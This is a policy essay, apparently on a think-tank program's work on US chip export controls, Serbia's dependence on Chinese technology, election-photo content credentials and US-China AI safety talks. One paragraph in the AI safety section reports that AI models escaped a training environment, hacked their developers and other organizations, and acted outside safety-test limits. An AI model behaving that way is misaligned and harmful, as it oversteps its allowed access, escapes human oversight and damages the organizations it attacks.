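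The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the loophole on November 19, 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s, and the Shanghai company's order is well over it.

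The Malaysian operator can't avoid the license requirement by spreading the chips across linked sites, or by signing up the Chinese customer after the chips arrive, because a change of use also requires a license. Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027, or 90 days, to get one. Advanced chips now also need a license in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil even if no Chinese customer is involved. American-owned buyers are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports.

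Some gaps remain. BIS will decide applications case by case, and the remote-access rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. Much also depends on whether suppliers can find out who really owns their customers.

By then, complaints about rented chips were common. The House had passed a bill to cover remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The week before the rule came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms. US authorities are also investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which would have broken the older rules.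 The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the new rule. Nothing connects the rule to Gorman's testimony, and the program does not appear to have commented on it.

### What the United States wants from Europe

The Trump administration is also promoting exports through the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies are invited to propose complete AI packages for foreign buyers, with chips, data centers, data systems, models, security and applications. The government can support the proposals it chooses with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy. The aim is for other countries to build their AI on American technology before they build it on Chinese technology.

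For Europe, this mostly means buying American chips. In a joint statement on the trade framework in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, which would help enforce the export controls by keeping technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

Under Gorman's 2024 plan, allies would have a larger role, taking part in joint analysis and helping to design a control regime. Her colleagues Sharinee Jagtiani and Dylan Welch have since argued for "managed interdependence" between the United States and Europe. According to the German Marshall Fund's summary of their article, each side would waste money and slow its own research by rebuilding what the other already has.

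The EU wants to make more of its own chips. Its Chips Act of 2023 set a goal of 20 percent of the world market by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors judged in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach it. The auditors cited a Commission forecast of 11.7 percent in 2030, up from 9.8 percent in 2022. Three months later, Intel dropped its plan for a factory in Magdeburg, Germany, which would have been one of the largest projects. Europe is still strong in chipmaking machines, which gives the Netherlands some bargaining power over export controls, but European data centers will still need chips that American companies design.

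### Do chip controls work?

Gorman defended the controls in a public debate at Johns Hopkins University in May 2025. According to Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?*, she and Will Hurd, a former congressman and CIA officer, argued that the controls could help the United States outpace China in AI. Their opponents were Susan Thornton, a former senior State Department official for East Asia, and Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm.

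In the debate, Gorman responded to the common objection that controls push China to make its own chips sooner, which the Trump administration used to argue for selling the H20. She said the United States and its allies hold chipmaking capabilities that China can't easily copy. She also quoted the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had said that its problem was chip bans rather than money, as IT Brief New Zealand reported. A speaker at a later Council on Foreign Relations briefing said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to match it for two years.

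This is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers, but weaker evidence that they keep China behind in AI. Triolo pointed out that China was already close, and DeepSeek had built a competitive model despite the shortage its chief executive complained about.

A more practical problem is smuggling, which Gorman acknowledged in 2024 could weaken the controls. Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of cases. Gorman called for better enforcement, and some in Congress now want the Commerce Department to track AI chips after they are sold. But the department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. If so, a larger budget and better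 software would not have prevented the delay.

Thornton mainly objected that American companies were giving up a third of the technology market. Gorman had partly conceded the point in her testimony, saying that acting alone risked the United States "shooting itself in the foot" as foreign competitors filled the gap. Joint controls would stop Dutch or Japanese companies from taking American firms' customers, but those companies would then lose sales too.

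Allies may also face retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The chips were simple and cheap, which shows that China can put pressure on Europe without leading in advanced chips.

Triolo said another drawback of the controls was that they had so far prevented real cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety, just as the technology was becoming more powerful. Hurd thought it more important for the United States to develop more powerful AI first, because he was certain that the Chinese government would not handle it well. The controls are only one of many reasons for distrust between the two countries, so it's hard to know how much cooperation there would have been without them.

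Thornton also said that allies did not want to join the controls because they don't see China as an enemy the way Americans do. In 2024, Gorman proposed helping allies build their own systems and agree on the threat. Trump's AI Action Plan goes further, proposing to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule and tariffs against allies that undercut American controls. Senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Gorman doesn't favor persuasion alone either, since she praised the 2022 controls as "holistic" and they already use the Foreign Direct Product Rule to reach companies abroad.

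## What does the program mean by democratic technology, and how does it judge China?

The program holds that technologies reflect some of the political values of the people who design them and write the rules for them. It therefore wants democracies to build their own values into new products and technical standards, and it worries about countries whose networks, cameras and data centers depend on Chinese suppliers. This idea has led the program to map Chinese technology abroad and test tools meant to support democracy. The maps are good evidence of dependence on China, but weaker evidence that technologies themselves are democratic or autocratic.

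### How a product can carry values

According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI, Democracy, and the Public Interest*, the program looks for ways to build democratic values into the design and governance of technologies. Gorman had given two examples in her 2023 testimony on Europe and China.

The first was a set of draft rules for generative AI that China's internet regulator had published that April. Companies would have to make systems that "reflect socialist core values", apply for a security assessment and take responsibility for everything their systems produced. Gorman thought the Chinese government was mainly afraid of losing control over information. The risk-based European and American approaches focus instead on harm to people's safety or rights.

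Her second example was Midjourney, an American company whose image generator blocked pictures of Xi Jinping but allowed satire of other political leaders. Its chief executive, David Holz, said he wanted to "minimize drama", and that access for people in China mattered more than users' ability to make satire. Gorman wanted American and European officials to raise such cases in their talks on AI.

The Midjourney case supports her claim that products carry values. But it also makes sorting technology by country harder to justify, because a company in a democracy chose to censor its own product.

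### The technology stack

Engineers use "technology stack" to mean all the hardware and software needed to run an application, and the program applies the term to a whole country's technology. Gorman developed this approach in a 2020 study for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, and three colleagues adapted it in 2022 to study Thailand, Myanmar, Uganda, Nigeria and Jamaica. *Deep Down in the Stack* (Jagtiani, 2025) describes the current version, which has five layers.

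| Layer | What it includes | What a hostile supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Cables, telecom equipment, satellites | Censor or shut down the internet, copy data |
| Data infrastructure | Data centers, cloud services | Expose sensitive data, disrupt services |
| Devices | Phones, cameras, connected cars, military equipment | Spy or attack through hidden access |
| Applications | E-government, online education, biotechnology, social media | Watch users, manipulate debate, disable vital systems |
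| Governance | Laws, norms, technical standards | Exploit legal loopholes, spread its own rules |

Standards belong in the last layer because they determine how equipment from many companies works. Jagtiani adds that those who shape a standard also learn its weaknesses.

The German Marshall Fund's *Wired for Influence* series applies the method to Serbia and to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, and a further report covers Germany. Dylan Welch's report on Central Asia also covers Russia, which has kept much of its Soviet-era influence there. At the series' launch in Washington in February 2026, speakers said countries find it hard to leave an established supplier even when a competitor offers better technology.

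### Serbia, layer by layer

Serbia has been a candidate for EU membership since 2012 and takes part in China's Digital Silk Road, a program of technology projects abroad. Jagtiani used official documents, news reports and interviews with civil society figures in Belgrade. She warns that her survey is incomplete and that her interviewees may not represent wider opinion.

State-owned Telekom Srbija has 56.8 percent of Serbia's broadband subscribers. In 2016 it began a €150 million upgrade of its landline network with the Chinese company Huawei. In 2020 Serbia promised the first Trump administration to keep "untrusted" suppliers out of its 5G network, but the signed text left out an earlier draft's five-year deadline for removing their equipment. Jagtiani expects Huawei to be a key partner in 5G, but this is one of her weaker findings because it relies on a 2020 article about an informal understanding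 and on one interviewee. Telekom Srbija's chief executive says the company has bought 5G base stations from Ericsson and Nokia.

Huawei rents space in Serbia's state data center in Kragujevac, where IBM was the first commercial tenant. China's aid agency gave Serbia a grant that paid for Huawei cloud equipment there, and Huawei financed a separate data center for the city. In 2022 Huawei had 11 percent of the Serbian data center market, slightly less than Japan's Fujitsu.

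**Devices.** In 2019 Serbia's interior minister announced 1,000 surveillance cameras for Belgrade without naming the supplier. Huawei's website had described the project, but the page disappeared soon afterwards. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, had saved a copy. When the group asked for the purchase documents, the ministry said they were confidential. Reporters at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty later found that 42 local governments had given contracts to the same Serbian company, which imports Chinese surveillance equipment. Serbia has also bought armed drones from China and border scanners from Nuctech, a partly state-owned Chinese company on the US Entity List.

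**Applications.** Huawei agreed to develop an AI platform for government services, and the Chinese company NetDragon agreed to create a national system for managing education. BGI, the genetics company that Gorman discussed in her 2024 testimony, helped set up a genome sequencing center, which sends its data, including prenatal test results, to the state data center in Kragujevac. The stack method is most useful here because someone who studied only genetics would miss that another Chinese company supplies equipment to that data center.

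Serbia's data protection law closely follows the EU's, but its maximum fine is about €17,000, while EU fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Serbian law doesn't cover video surveillance. The government twice proposed legalizing biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or other physical features. It withdrew the first bill after a public outcry and the second after discussions with experts and the public.

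Jagtiani wants the EU to assess technology risks in candidate countries, discuss technological dependence in membership talks, and support Serbia's data protection commissioner and watchdog groups. She advises the United States to develop the stack method with allies, press Serbia for a deadline on untrusted suppliers, and invest alongside European and Japanese public banks. She says Serbia should use more suppliers and put long-term security ahead of a low price.

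### What the map can't show

A map of this kind shows which companies are present and where a country would struggle to replace them, but not whether China has used its position. The table lists things a hostile supplier could do, and Jagtiani describes no case of China spying on Serbia or cutting off a service there. She argues that China's 2017 intelligence law gives the Chinese state access to data that its companies hold, which is a good reason for caution but not evidence of what has happened in Serbia.

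Serbian authorities committed the abuses she describes. In 2024 Amnesty International found that Serbian police had installed spyware on a journalist's phone after a traffic stop. The European Values Center cites an investigation that found officials had used Chinese technology to track activists, though the authorities say they have not deployed facial recognition. A government could also use cameras made outside China to follow protesters.

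Serbia's choice of suppliers may have little to do with politics. *Digital Silk Road Builds Big Balkan Shadow*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, attributes China's strong position in the Balkans to years of investment, long telecom contracts and gifts to security services, rather than to loyalty to Beijing. If that's right, Jagtiani's call for joint investment will probably matter more than her proposal that the EU publicize what it already does for Serbia.

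### Europe's own supply chains

The EU has begun to examine its own suppliers in a similar way. In February 2026 the German Marshall Fund team reported on a new EU toolbox for securing communications and information technology supply chains. The EU published the toolbox with two risk assessments, one of connected and automated vehicles and one of border detection equipment, the kind Nuctech sells to Serbia.

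The toolbox is voluntary, but the program's staff called it part of a "regulatory ratchet" because it could become the basis for binding bans if the EU passes its proposed law on high-risk suppliers. They advised readers to watch which industries the EU assesses next and how companies respond. They also mentioned European worries about American dominance of cloud services, which suggest that Europeans may want to depend less on American suppliers as well as Chinese ones.

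### Building democratic tools

The program's more positive proposal is to invest in what it calls democracy-affirming technologies. The German Marshall Fund's *Democratic by Design*, a May 2025 report by Gorman and three colleagues, defines them as technologies "intentionally designed to protect and promote democratic values". García de Viedma and Roche, in *Mapping Democracy-Affirming Technologies Worldwide*, distinguish them from "tech for democracy", meaning any product people use for a democratic purpose, such as an online voting system.

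Gorman and her colleagues made five recommendations:

- Newsrooms, social media companies and other websites should build existing tools into their products.
- Governments, companies, universities and foundations should fund research scholarships.
- Governments should work with hackers to find weaknesses in new tools.
- Funders should pay for training and documentation, and for trials of new uses.
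- Governments should explain how the tools improve cybersecurity and national security.

The report draws on two pilot projects. One was a hackathon in Mexico City, where a team used facial recognition to search the internet for deepfakes of the person using the tool. The other was the Elections Content Credentials Repository, the program's online archive of election photographs.

Content credentials depend on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can make. For example, when a photographer takes a picture at a polling station, the camera or editing software can attach a signed record to it. An editor who crops the picture can add that change to the record and sign again. A reader's software can then check the signatures, and the check fails if someone has tampered with the signed picture or its record.

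The easiest way to defeat the system is to remove the record, for example by taking a screenshot. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British partners, recommends two backups: a digital watermark in the picture itself, and a system that recognizes the picture by its visual "fingerprint" and finds the missing record.

Even a complete record doesn't prove a picture is truthful, because someone can put a false caption on a real photograph. Credentials are voluntary, so a missing record doesn't prove a picture is fake. The agencies warn that people may still come to distrust unsigned pictures once most pictures have credentials. That would be unfair to witnesses with good reason to stay anonymous. The World Privacy Forum has also raised questions about how the standard could affect people's privacy and identity.

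For the archive, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) signed pictures of Mexican, Canadian, Indian and US elections with software from Truepic, according to the German Marshall Fund. The Mexican agency Obturador used Microsoft's tools. In its announcement of the Mexican trial, the German Marshall Fund (2024) called the CBC's part a "limited test" and said the CBC was signing photographs taken by others. Those credentials therefore depended on the CBC's own checks and didn't come from the camera.

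The trial showed that newsrooms could use credentials, and the program concluded that existing media equipment can be made to work with them. The trial did not establish whether voters noticed the credentials or became better at spotting fakes. Gorman said adoption was the remaining challenge and that the tools had to become "as common as driver's licenses".

Both democracies and authoritarian states have rules on labels of this kind. Gorman's 2023 testimony mentions that China already required watermarks on AI-generated content, and the EU AI Act has its own marking rules. The important differences are who can read the label, what else it reveals, and what a government does with the information.

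### Talking to China about AI safety

Most of the program's work on China is about competition, but Welch argued for cooperation in *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (September 2026). The paper followed a summer of alarming incidents. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organizations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of safety tests.

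Welch wanted Trump and Xi, who were about to meet in Washington, to start building the channels their governments would need once the risks became harder to ignore. He expected little immediate progress because earlier talks had mostly produced frustration and the two countries have different priorities, politics and AI business models. Trump had also rejected calls to slow down, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

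The summit opened on September 24 (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The two leaders had already agreed to an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to share best practices and keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest that technical officials use the dialogue to regularly compare ways of testing for a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to offer concessions, and chip controls would stay off the agenda. They say a 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the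 conversation drifted to trade and politics. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues that it matters more for both countries to get better at building AI safely than to adopt the same measures.

This kind of cooperation can fit the program's mission of winning a competition with autocrats. An American company loses little if a Chinese competitor learns to stop its models from hacking third parties. Cooperation is harder to reconcile with that mission when a safety method also makes Chinese models more reliable, and so more attractive to the countries the program wants to win over. Hedlin points out that most of the capable models that anyone can download are already Chinese.

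The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further than Triolo's objection to chip controls, arguing that America's whole approach to China could upend progress toward a global framework for AI safety. Welch's proposal answers this only in part, because officials can talk while their companies race, and each company still has a reason to release a model before testing is finished.

### Can technology be democratic or autocratic?

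One objection is that people's choices matter more than the technology. A report from IE University, in Spain, quotes Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser, who in 2021 launched the international contest that promoted the term "democracy-affirming technologies". He said at the launch that no technology is guaranteed to support democratic values and that people must develop and use it responsibly. Gorman and her colleagues accept part of this argument, since they use the facial recognition tool from Mexico City to show that good design can make a technology often associated with repression serve democratic purposes. Design affects what a product makes easy, but a later owner could use the same tool against protesters.

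A second problem is that democracies also spy on people. In early 2026 the Pentagon considered declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally uses for Chinese companies. Anthropic did not want the military to use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while defense officials insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". The program's newsletter did not take a side on the limits, but suggested that such debates belong in more public forums than contract negotiations. That is reasonable, because public debate is one of the advantages of democracies. Even in Serbia, public pressure helped stop a surveillance law. This also means that the important difference between countries lies more in their institutions than in their cameras or software.

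European distrust of American companies is harder for the program to answer. Gorman noted in 2023 that Europeans had for decades seen the United States, rather than China, as their main technology competitor. She suggested that the United States adopt rules that treat companies from every country alike, such as a federal privacy law. Such rules would address European fears about how American companies use data, but not about losing access to American technology.

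That fear became more concrete in June 2026. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the publicly available one. By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users. A European company that relied on either model would have faced the problem Jagtiani warns Serbia about, but caused by an ally.

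The program's stack method could help Europeans judge this risk too, because its five layers aren't specific to China. The program has used it to map Chinese companies and, in Central Asia, Russian influence. Mapping American companies in Germany with the same questions about dependence and disruption would be a fairer test of whether the supplier's political system matters as much as the program believes.
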